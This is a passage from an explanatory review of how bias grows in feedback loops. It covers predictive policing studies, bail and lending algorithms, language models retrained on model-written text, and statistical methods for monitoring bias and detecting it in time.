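|---|---|---|---|
| The racial gap in police share grew | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| The racial gap in police relative to crime grew | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Inequality between neighbourhoods grew | 100% | 75% | 37.5% |

PredPol's gaps also changed fastest in most settings on three of the four measures. On the fourth, the racial gap in police share, hot spots policing with one month of data changed fastest in 62.5% of settings. The long-memory version was the slowest on both neighbourhood measures in 75% of settings, which fits the earlier arithmetic on retraining, in which old records dilute each new batch. But the long-memory version had the same records as PredPol, so their difference comes from how each model uses its data.

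Some of the apparent improvements in racial fairness may not last. In every setting where a racial gap shrank, the police focus had started on one group and was moving towards the other. The gap is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show which group gets more police. If Black neighbourhoods start with 2 points more policing and the balance shifts one point a month towards white neighbourhoods, the gap goes from 2 to 1 to 0, then back to 1 and 2. In a study that ended after two months, the bias would seem to have vanished.

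Which group the loop affected depended on which crimes the data included. When the data included all crimes, PredPol unexpectedly directed police increasingly to white neighbourhoods in most settings. Eight of the ten places it most often over-policed (gave a larger share of police than their share of crime) were mostly white, including Mount Vernon and Canton. With aggravated assaults alone, nine of the ten places that the three methods most often over-policed were mostly Black.

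Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's faster amplification could eventually make it the less fair system, but their simulation is too short to show whether this happens. They stopped it at 300 days because shifts in real crime would have become hard to separate from feedback. They also assume that all crimes were recorded, that one reporting rate applies to the whole city, and that patrols don't deter crime. The eight settings all use one city's records from one period, so "75% of settings" doesn't mean a 75% chance of the same result elsewhere.

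### Analysts against an algorithm in Los Angeles

A field trial in Los Angeles compared an algorithm with human crime analysts. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests from three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the areas on 249 randomly chosen days and an analyst picked them on 261 days, but the officers didn't know which. The analysts could use any technology and intelligence available, so "manual" here means skilled staff with computers.

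The racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions or inside the target areas. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's areas as inside the analysts' areas. The algorithm's areas also had more crime, and relative to the number of crimes, arrests were no more frequent:

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's areas | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's areas |
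|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant. The results are good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm didn't immediately change who was arrested. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show whether arrests were fair under either method, because both could have been equally biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest.

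Semsar and colleagues object that the trial didn't measure how patrols become concentrated after long use, which is where a feedback loop would appear. The trial's design would also make a loop hard to detect. The algorithm and the analysts directed patrols in the same streets on different days, presumably using the same crime records. If patrols on the algorithm's days had skewed those records, the analysts would have used the skewed records too, and their days would still have looked like the algorithm's. A test of amplification would need separate areas, each with its own records, and enough time for any difference in patrol patterns to appear.

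The algorithm also learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Victims usually report these crimes, so runaway feedback like that in the urn model was less likely. Brantingham and colleagues say there would be reason for pessimism if a department used arrests or more discretionary offences instead.

Later field evidence on PredPol is less reassuring. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that added two types of burglary to the program's inputs in November 2019. The change altered the target areas officers received, but the program kept calculating the old ones in the background. Jabri could therefore compare places officers had been told to patrol with similar places that the program would have chosen but that no longer appeared on their maps.

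The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 target areas. They also widened the Black-white gap in arrests for serious violence, because arrests of white people fell, and in arrests after traffic incidents, probably because arrests of Black people rose. The study compares directed patrols with no directed patrols, so it doesn't show what analysts would have done. Patrols lowered the count of serious crimes but seem to have raised the count of traffic offences, so Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes go into the prediction.

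### When a model is less biased than the people it replaces

The best-known evidence in favour of algorithms comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on defendants whom New York City judges had released. Some judges were stricter than others, which helped the researchers estimate what defendants jailed by the strict judges would have done if released. They calculated that releasing people by predicted risk could reduce crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime, while also narrowing racial disparities.

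Bartlett, Morse and colleagues compared mortgage lenders that decide largely by algorithm with lenders that deal with borrowers face to face. In a 2019 version of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, they reported that both kinds of lender charged Black and Latino borrowers more than other borrowers of equal risk, but that the gap was about 40% smaller at the algorithmic lenders. In the version published in 2022, the two kinds of lender had similar gaps on one major class of mortgage, while the algorithmic lenders had smaller gaps on some government-insured loans.

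A more recent bail study is less favourable to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a risk score based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the person without it. Manual decisions here are those a judge made without the score.

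The random design partly gets around the problem of selective labels. People who would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail are equally common among cases with and without the score, so if the judge releases more of them when the score is available, the judge must be demanding unnecessary bail from fewer. In interim data on 1,891 cases, the score didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. The researchers could also calculate limits on how well the score would have done alone, and found that it would have done worse than the judge, mainly by demanding bail from more people who didn't need it. A large language model deciding alone would also have done worse than the judge.

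These findings concern accuracy and don't settle which option treats racial groups more equally. They also come from one county and one simple score, which is a much weaker benchmark than a model trained on New York's records. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* suggests the answer depends heavily on the judge. When judges in that study overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic events.

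So a model can be more or less biased than the people it replaces. Li and colleagues' retrained hiring model would have interviewed a smaller share of Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters did. But none of the bail or lending studies followed a model as it retrained on the results of its own decisions, so they measured the size of the bias but not how fast a training loop would make it grow. For example, a model with a gap that starts at 6 points and grows by a tenth each year would look less biased in the first year than people with a constant gap of 10 points, but its gap would pass theirs in the sixth year.

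### Comparisons that nobody has made

The most obvious missing experiment is one that completes the loop. Researchers could continue Glickman and Sharot's study by training a second network on the people whom the first one influenced, then a third, and so on. They could also run an equally long chain of people, like the one Hardy and colleagues used, on the same faces. This would show whether the network's 12-point jump repeats, shrinks or happens only once. Giving some of the chains cleaner answers would also show how much the results depend on noisy ones.

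A field study would need organisations willing to keep some branches on human decisions while others use a model that retrains on its own results. Researchers would have to keep separate records for the two sets of branches and track the gap between groups in each set for several years. They would also need some outcomes for people each set rejected, because without them they couldn't fully see either set's errors.

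A study comparing human decisions with automated loops should include more than individual judgement. Participants in the laboratory worked alone for less than an hour, whereas real offices have appeals, training, new managers and colleagues who disagree. Some of these may correct a bias, while others may spread it, as when a department writes one manager's habit into its guidelines. In Benson and Lepage's retail data, managers didn't seem to react to each other's experiences, which would keep a false belief inside one shop but also stop a correction from spreading.

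Researchers also need to report how much bias grows both per round and per year, because a network can add less bias than a panel of people in each round and still add more in a year. None of the studies that compare people with models measures both.

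## What happens when language models are trained on text written by models?

The text a language model writes can become training data for the next model, so a training loop can form even if the model makes no decisions about people. The bias in these loops is usually an association, such as how strongly a model links the word "nurse" with women.

### How model-written text enters training data

Some model-written text is added to training data on purpose. Developers have one language model write example questions and answers, known as synthetic data, then use them to fine-tune another (train it further on a narrower set of text). This reduces the need to pay people for examples, as Zhang, Wei and Zhang describe in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026). A company can also save its customers' questions and the model's answers, and train the next version on both.

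Model-written text also enters training data by accident, when developers collect pages from the web. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by mid-2025 AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 9% of English-language pages in a mid-2026 sample. Pew's figure is lower mainly because its sample includes many pages published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Among pages dated after that release, Pew also found a share of 35%, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages may not be typical.

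Developers filter pages and add text from other sources, so neither figure measures the share of model-written text in any company's training data.

### Losing variety is different from gaining bias

The first research on these loops was about quality and variety. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which each model trains on the previous model's output, and rare kinds of content disappear as the output drifts from the original data. Chance alone can cause this. If one biography in a thousand is about a lighthouse keeper and a model writes a thousand biographies, there is a 37% chance that none will be about one. A model trained only on those biographies would then learn nothing about lighthouse keepers. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf tested the effect with logic expressions, which a program can check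 for correctness. The output remained correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed the loss of variety without stopping it.

Hardt finds that, in theory, a fairly small amount of real text keeps retraining stable if the model reproduces its training mix exactly. For example, if a tenth of each round's text comes from people and the rest from the latest model, each round removes a tenth of the remaining difference between the model's text and human text. Real models learn from limited samples and copy imperfectly, which is probably why Briesch and colleagues still saw variety decline. *LLM Biases* (2026) analyses retraining on limited samples and proves that output becomes more concentrated when some of the data come from the deployed model.

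Losing variety is different from becoming more socially biased. Suppose a model writes biographies of nurses, and one in ten is about a man. If the biographies start repeating the same few phrases but one in ten is still about a man, the model has lost variety without becoming more biased. If the phrasing stays varied but none are about men any longer, the bias has grown. Both can happen together, since a minority's cases are often among the rare ones.

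In *Bias Amplification* (2025), a Holistic AI summary of their own research, Wang, Wu and Zhang report evidence that bias amplification and model collapse are separate. They used American political news to test GPT-2 as it trained repeatedly on synthetic text, and the model leaned further to the right with each cycle. They tried three remedies, including the deliberate overfitting that Taori and Hashimoto had used, but the bias kept growing even when collapse was under control. Different sets of neurons (small units inside the model) also seemed to cause the two effects.

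### Five rounds of synthetic biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* measured social bias over repeated training. The researchers used Bias in Bios, about 300,000 biographies labelled with each person's gender and one of 28 professions. Some professions had roughly a hundred times as many biographies as others, so the researchers kept an equal number from each, 27,752 in total. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on these human-written biographies.

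The model then wrote new biographies in one of two ways. With the seeded method, it continued a real biography from its first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the few-shot method, the researchers gave it three real biographies from one profession as examples, and it wrote another. They trained the model on the results and had the updated model write the next set, repeating this for five rounds and discarding the old synthetic text each time. In the recursive regime, they kept training the same model. In the iterative regime, they returned to the same starting model each round, so only the text carried over between rounds. For comparison, they kept training another model on the human biographies.

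Their main fairness test uses real biographies that the model hasn't trained on. For each one, the model chooses between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The researchers compared how often it was right for men and for women in each of 28 professions, then combined the differences into one figure, using an average that gives large differences extra weight. This figure, called the equal opportunity gap, would be zero if the model recognised men and women equally well in every profession.

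| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Seeded, recursive | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Few-shot, recursive | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Seeded, iterative | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, iterative | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

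The gap widened, at least for a time, in all four synthetic settings, and stayed roughly level when the model was trained on human text. It changed far more for some professions than on average. After five seeded recursive rounds, the model recognised male attorneys 49 percentage points more often than female ones, up from 21 points at the start. The alternative to "attorney" was "paralegal", so it was labelling many female attorneys as paralegals. It recognised male nurses 43 points less often than female nurses, up from 9.

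People wrote nearly half the text in each seeded round, because the real openings stayed in the data. The gap still grew, perhaps because the opening usually reveals the person's gender and the model then fills in the career.

The researchers call this pattern fairness collapse. Their main claim is that fairness worsens before the usual measures of a language model show serious trouble. This is clearest in the first seeded iterative round, where the gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed at 42%. In the seeded recursive runs, perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over five rounds, while the score on SoFA, another test of gender stereotypes, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02.

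The perplexity result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers measured it on each round's own training text. If model-written text is easier to predict, perplexity can fall even as the model gets worse at predicting human text. The MMLU results are also mixed. In the seeded recursive runs, the score had already dropped to 36% by the third round, before the biggest rise in the gap in the fourth.

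The human-only model provides a better test. After four more rounds, it scored 35% on MMLU and the seeded recursive model scored 34%, so repeated training on biographies damaged general ability about equally, regardless of their source. But the gap was 12.6 points for the human-only model and 20.4 points for the seeded recursive model.

The researchers report that going back to the starting model each round limits the damage, but their results only partly support this. With seeded text, the gap peaked lower that way (18.3 against 20.4), while with few-shot text it peaked slightly higher (19.7 against 18.8).

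### An earlier experiment with pictures

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) had already examined how such loops affect minority groups, using pictures instead of text. It covers three ways a model can change the data that later models learn from. The model's predictions can become labels, its generated pictures can become training pictures, and people it serves badly can leave and stop supplying data.

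In one set of experiments, each classifier learned from labels the previous classifier had assigned. Accuracy dropped by 10% to 15% over 40 rounds on two collections of digits, which the researchers had coloured to create artificial groups. In another set, each image generator also learned from the previous generator's pictures. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the minority gender group's share of generated pictures fell to 0% in fewer than ten rounds.

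It was hard to predict which group would lose out. The images in one collection of digits blurred into something like an 8, which changed the mix of digits but hardly affected the balance between the colour groups. With FairFace, a collection of pictures balanced by race and gender, image quality fell badly but the groups stayed balanced. Collapse can therefore ruin a dataset without making the balance between groups more skewed.

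Wyllie and colleagues then tried to push the loop in the other direction. They borrowed the idea of algorithmic reparation from Davis, Williams and Yang, who propose using models to make up for past discrimination, or abandoning a system where no model is appropriate. Their sampling method, STAR, simulates a small part of this by controlling which examples enter each batch of training data:

1. Draw more examples than the batch needs, typically 25% more.
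2. Use classifiers to label each example's class and group.
3. Give every combination of class and group an equal quota, and fill as much of it as possible.
4. Fill any places left over at random.

Suppose a batch needs 100 examples and there are two classes and two groups, so each of the four combinations has a quota of 25. The method draws 125 examples. If only 10 of them belong to the rarest combination, the other 15 places in its quota go to randomly chosen examples, most of them probably from the majority. The batch is more balanced than before, but the four combinations are still not equally represented.

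Wyllie and colleagues found that STAR reduced unfairness in the chains of classifiers on both digit collections and on CelebA. It didn't help on FairFace, because the first generator produced too few usable pictures of most races. Using STAR to train the generators preserved the balance of groups and classes better than using it on the classifiers alone, but sometimes reduced accuracy. STAR also has an inherent risk, because repeatedly selecting the same scarce group exposes its examples to more rounds of mislabelling and distortion.

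When half of the training data were real, the classifiers did much better even without STAR, and STAR helped less. The researchers chose equal quotas for simplicity and don't claim that meeting them would amount to justice.

### When the users who get worse answers leave

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated the departure of users in experiments with language models. As users from one group leave, their prompts (the questions or openings they supply) make up less of the next round's data. No real users took part. In the main experiments, the researchers reduced the disadvantaged group's share of prompts on a fixed schedule.

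One task was to continue news articles. The share of prompts from left-leaning articles, the disadvantaged group, fell from 40% to 22% over three rounds. After each round, the model continued 1,000 test articles, half from each side, and a classifier judged which way each continuation leaned. An unbiased model should lean right about 50% of the time. The results for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, were:

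| Training method | Who wrote the text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training the same model | Model | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Keep training the same model | People | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Start again from the base model | Model | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Start again from the base model | People | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

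The shrinking share of left-leaning articles moved the model slightly to the right even when people had written all the text. Model-written text moved it much further, especially when the researchers kept training the same model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that user feedback speeds up the growth of this kind of bias when the same model keeps training, but their results for another model, Llama 2, raise a doubt. Its right-leaning share started at 58.0%. After three rounds, it was 70.6% when the loop reused the same prompts, 74.0% with fresh prompts and a shrinking share of them from left-leaning users, and 74.6% with fresh prompts and a constant share from those users. In this test, the extra growth seems to have come from the fresh prompts rather than the loss of left-leaning users.

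A second task measured whether models preferred factual writing to creative writing, and that preference also grew. A third compared accuracy on easy mathematics problems, from Chinese school exams, with accuracy on hard ones, from olympiads. The gap narrowed, but only as the models got worse at mathematics overall. For example, if accuracy fell from 80% to 50% on easy problems and from 40% to 25% on hard ones, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 25.

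Something similar happened in the few-shot recursive runs on biographies. The gap returned almost to its starting level, but the model's MMLU score had fallen to 25%, the score expected from random guessing on a four-choice exam.

### Why bias sometimes levels off or falls

Bias can also fall without the model getting worse. Wang and colleagues repeated the news task with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They chose the better answer with a program that detects gibberish, regardless of its politics. With a shrinking share of left-leaning prompts, the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3% over three rounds, and the writing became more coherent. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate everything in a text, including its slant. Training on pairs reinforces only the differences between the better answer and the worse one,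 so a slant that both share may have little effect. The researchers call these experiments preliminary.

Bias may also stay stable because nobody retrains the model. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues gave the model Gemma-2-2b a set of instructions, had it write new ones from them, and fed those back in for three generations without retraining it. They started with instruction sets at three levels of gender bias. They measured the results by comparing the overall meaning of each instruction with typically male and typically female examples, and by counting stereotyped pairs of words, such as "she" with "nurse".

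| Starting set | Bias by meaning, start | Bias by meaning, end | Bias by word pairs, start | Bias by word pairs, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bias | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Medium bias | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| High bias | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

By the first measure, bias rose in the sets that started low and fell in those that started higher, so Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the text moves towards a level set by the model. That makes sense for a model that never changes, because the influence of the starting instructions fades while the model's own tendencies stay the same. But retraining can change those tendencies. Three generations are also too few to show where the text would settle, since the most biased set was still at 0.20 and falling.

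For the medium set, bias fell by one of their measures and rose by the other. The biography experiments also gave conflicting results. Over five seeded recursive rounds, the equal opportunity gap and the SoFA score rose, but on CrowS-Pairs, a test made up of sentence pairs, the model chose the more stereotyped sentence slightly less often at the end (55.6%) than at the start (57.8%). A researcher who had used only CrowS-Pairs might have reported no growth in bias.

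Human text kept bias fairly stable in both the biography and news experiments, but text from a second model was a poor substitute. When half of the synthetic news came from a different language model, the right-leaning share still rose from 61.6% to 71.8%. Zhang and colleagues prove that models training on each other's output will settle if each round contains enough real data, though people selecting good output from one model can, under some conditions, make another worse.

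### From small experiments to the largest models

The language models in these retraining experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading developers' models have. Larger models could do better or worse. On the mathematics task, simulated user feedback slowed the decline of a model with 1.5 billion parameters but sped up the decline of one with 7 billion.

The data also differed from what a large developer would use. Most of the runs in which bias grew strongly used narrow sets of biographies or news, a high share of model-written text, and little or none of the earlier data. A general-purpose model trains on a much broader mixture, including text from before 2022. As a rough guide to the effect of the mixture, Taori and Hashimoto's limit would be about 1.5 times the calibration error of a single round if models wrote 35% of the new text in each round, as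 on recent websites, and five times if they wrote 80%. But they assume that one model writes all the synthetic text, and a developer that produces synthetic data deliberately could use a much higher share than 35%.

Outsiders mostly can't find out how much of a model's training data is human-written and how much is model-written. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* cites several studies in which newer language models are more biased than older ones, and notes that nearly all such research comes from people without access to the major companies' training data. Those studies can't show that model-written text is the cause, because developers also change a model's size and training methods between versions. The essay recommends that companies disclose their data sources, keep older models available, and give researchers copies of each model from successive stages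 of training. Researchers could then check whether bias rises at the stage when model-written text is added.

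## How can amplification be noticed in time, and do human reviewers catch it?

An organisation can tell whether bias in a training loop is growing only if it has kept comparable figures from earlier retraining rounds. If it starts measuring in the tenth round, it can see how large the bias is but not whether it has grown.

### What to record in each round

The most direct way to notice amplification is to measure how often the system selects people from each group and how often it is wrong about them. Many systems have several decision points. In hiring, for example, a model may recommend candidates, a recruiter may open some of their CVs, and a manager may invite a few of them to interview. Measuring the rates at every point shows where a gap between groups arises. If staff correct for a skewed model, the rates for the final decision alone can hide the skew.

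The organisation should also compare how often each answer appears in the training data with how often the model outputs it. This difference is the calibration error in Taori and Hashimoto's theory. The organisation should record whether a model labelled each case, selected it, or showed a suggestion to the person who labelled it, so that it knows what proportion of its data the model influenced. Finally, it needs a fixed outside test set of cases that people labelled without seeing any model's answer and that never enter the training data.

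The earlier "nurse" example, with a true share of 60% and people supplying 20% of the later labels, shows why one of these figures isn't enough. The log for the first four models would be:

| Recorded figure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" in the training data | 60% | 64% | 67.2% | 69.8% |
| "Nurse" in the output | 65% | 69% | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| Output minus training data | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
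| Training labels from a model | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Output minus outside test set | 5 points | 9 points | 12.2 points | 14.8 points |

A team that compared the model's output only with its training data would see a steady 5-point gap and might conclude that nothing was changing. Measured against the outside test set, the error has nearly tripled. The proportion of model-generated labels helps determine how far the error can grow (here, to 25 points), so the team can also use it to forecast.

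A fixed test set eventually goes out of date, for example if the true share of nurses falls. The team can replace it, as long as they run at least one model on both the old set and the new one. Otherwise they can't tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

### Tests that look good while bias grows

Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign because it can rise along with bias, as it did in the experiment with dog pictures. Accuracy on recent records can mislead even more, because an earlier model may have supplied the answers used to measure it.

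Suppose a model mislabels 30% of female doctors as nurses. The team tests its successor on 1,000 recent pictures of female doctors, of which people labelled 200 correctly and the old model labelled the other 800. If the new model makes the same mistakes as the old one, it agrees with all 800 of the old model's labels and gets 60 of the other 200 pictures wrong. The measured error rate is 6%, a fifth of the true rate. If the old model had labelled 900 of the pictures, the measured error rate would be 3%, although the new model would be no better.

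Teams often check label quality by seeing whether several people gave the same label. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that this check can overstate quality when everyone saw the same suggestion from a model. If the suggestion is wrong and they all accept it, they will agree on a wrong label.

### A Danish job portal, month by month

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, offers an example of monitoring by decision point. Its recruiters fill vacancies from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, a model has recommended 100 candidates to them for each vacancy. They can use or skip this list before searching the database themselves.

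Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, followed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. (Kaya works at Jobindex.) For each month and each step, they divided the chance that a woman's CV was selected by the chance that a man's was. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a ratio below 1 means that women had the lower chance. The model's top candidates had an average ratio of 0.70. The recruiters' ratios were:

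| Step | Recruiters who skipped the model's list | Recruiters who looked at it |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the candidate in a list | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Opened the full CV | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Contacted the candidate | 0.81 | 0.85 |

If Jobindex had recorded only whom its recruiters contacted, it would have seen a ratio above the four-fifths threshold and missed the larger skew in the model. That skew would matter a great deal if the company later contacted the model's top candidates automatically. However, the ratio can also fall for reasons other than bias. It compares candidates with everyone in the database, so a month with many construction vacancies could lower it even if recruiters treated equally qualified men and women alike.

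Nobody retrained the model during the study, yet the ratio for its top candidates rose by about 0.002 a month. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the mix of men and women in the database may have changed. A team that does retrain its model could easily attribute such a drift to the retraining. To avoid this mistake, it can keep a copy of its first model and run it on each month's cases, since any change in that copy's results must come from the cases.

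The portal also had trouble measuring its own results. In 2021 it stopped asking job seekers for their gender, to keep recruiters from considering it, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names. Their method could classify 94.5% of people and was nearly always right. But a first name doesn't show whether someone has a disability, so a company that doesn't collect this information can't monitor how its model treats disabled applicants.

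### How many cases does it take to see a gap?

Even a fair system will select slightly different shares of two groups by chance. Before testing for a gap, a team has to decide what size of gap it wants to catch, how often it wants to catch it, and how often it will accept a false alarm. Teams usually choose 5% significance, which means a false alarm in one test out of 20 when there is no gap, and 80% power, which means catching a real gap of the chosen size four times out of five.

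The number of cases needed in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 50% and 55%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,600 cases per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases.

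| Gap between two rates near 50% | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 400 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |

If an employer receives 200 applications a week and 5% come from a minority group, it collects ten cases a week from that group and needs more than three years to reach 1,600. Because the majority sample is larger, with 19 majority applicants for each minority applicant, about 830 minority cases are enough, but these still take 83 weeks to arrive. If the employer updates its model weekly, the cases will come from 83 different versions, and an average across them may not describe any one version well.

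A test run too early, with only 160 cases per group, would miss a real 5-point gap about six times out of seven. A manager who reads "no significant difference" as "no difference" would then approve most updates that create such a gap.

Growth in a gap is even harder to detect, because the team has to compare two gaps, each calculated from two uncertain rates. Confirming that a gap has widened from 5 points to 6 between rounds would take about 78,000 cases per group in each round.

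Running the old and new versions of a model on the same stored applications is a much more sensitive way to detect changes in the model itself, because most of the random variation cancels out. Suppose the two versions disagree on 30 of 2,000 applicants from the minority group, and the new version rejects 25 of those 30 while the old one rejects the other five. The group's selection rate has fallen by only one percentage point, but a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times if the disagreements were random. The method doesn't require outcome data, so a team can use it before releasing an update. But it detects only changes in whom the model selects, and can't show whether the new rejections are mistakes.

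Frequent testing, however, produces false alarms. If a team runs a separate test on new cases every week at 5% significance, and there is never any gap, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). With ten groups to compare, it should expect about 26. Staff who have investigated 20 false alarms may well ignore the next alarm, even if it is real.

The team can require stronger evidence from each test by dividing the 5% threshold by 52. This keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm for one comparison at about 5%, but each weekly test then needs about 3,400 cases per group instead of 1,600. Few employers receive that many in a week. It might be more realistic to compare model versions on stored cases before each update and test live results once a quarter.

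### When the outcome takes a year

Suppose a lender updates its model every week but waits a year to see whether a borrower repays. By the time it can fully check the first week's loans, it has updated the model 52 times. If each update widened a 5-point gap by 1% of its size, the gap would have reached 8.4 points by then. The check would also apply to the first version of the model, which the lender stopped using nearly a year earlier.

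However, if the lender in this example trains only on completed loans, its own decisions can't influence the model for a year either, no matter how often it retrains. The danger is greater when the model learns from earlier signals, such as clicks, interviews or first instalments, but the outcome people care about takes a year. With weekly retraining, the loop can then run 52 times before anyone sees that outcome.

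Three methods can give some warning in the meantime.

| Method | When results arrive | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early indicators, such as approval rates or missed first payments | Days to months | A sudden change in how the system treats a group | The indicator may be a poor proxy for the outcome |
| Holdout | As slowly as the outcome itself | How results differ with and without the model | Few cases, especially from small groups |
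| Simulation before deployment | Hours or days | Whether a loop could grow under stated assumptions | It leaves out any feedback that the designers didn't expect |

Early indicators are the easiest to check. A lender can see on the same day if approvals for one group have dropped. But early indicators can give false reassurance. The health-care algorithm, for example, looked fair when its users checked it against costs. Once the real outcomes are known, the lender should check whether the indicator predicted them equally well for each group.

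A holdout is a set of cases kept free of the model's influence, for example a random 5% of applications that staff decide without seeing the model's score. It is the only one of the three methods that can separate the model's effect from changes in the applicants or the economy. The cases must be chosen at random. Recruiters at Jobindex skipped the model's list for 37% of vacancies, but those vacancies aren't a proper holdout because the recruiters chose them, often based on how difficult a vacancy seemed.

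Holdouts are also small. If the lender receives 1,000 applications a week and holds out 5%, a group that makes up a twentieth of applicants supplies two or three held-out cases a week. Collecting 1,600 of them would take about 12 years.

A team can simulate a year of weekly updates in an afternoon and try settings that would be unethical to test on real applicants. The results depend on the designers' assumptions, as in the policing simulations that assumed patrols don't deter crime. Simulation is most useful for finding out which figures would change first if a loop were amplifying bias, so the team knows what to watch after release.

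### Do reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

Many organisations rely on a person to approve each recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without any human review. To test how well such reviews work, the researchers asked 528 people recruited online to choose three of five job candidates within four minutes. Four candidates had equally good résumés, and of these, two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Because participants had to pick three, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more people from one group than the other.

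Each participant did this four times, once without advice and three times with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers controlled how biased the recommendations were. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, the results were:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
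| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Always for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only a little. Those who called the recommendations poor still followed some of them.

The experiment may overstate the problem because the candidates were equally good, so participants had no strong reason to reject the advice and could reasonably use it to break a tie. But a biased model can also do harm unnoticed in such cases, because each choice looks defensible. The bias becomes visible only when someone counts many choices, which a reviewer who sees one vacancy at a time can't do.

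Seeing more cases doesn't necessarily help either. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, had participants choose between pairs of job candidates, 20 pairs alone, then 20 with AI recommendations, then 20 alone again. In all 14 of the middle pairs that matched a man against a woman, the AI recommended the same sex. Participants followed it 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified. Asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything about the AI, only eight of 294 mentioned a systematic bias. (The question was optional and open-ended, so others may have noticed and not written it down.)

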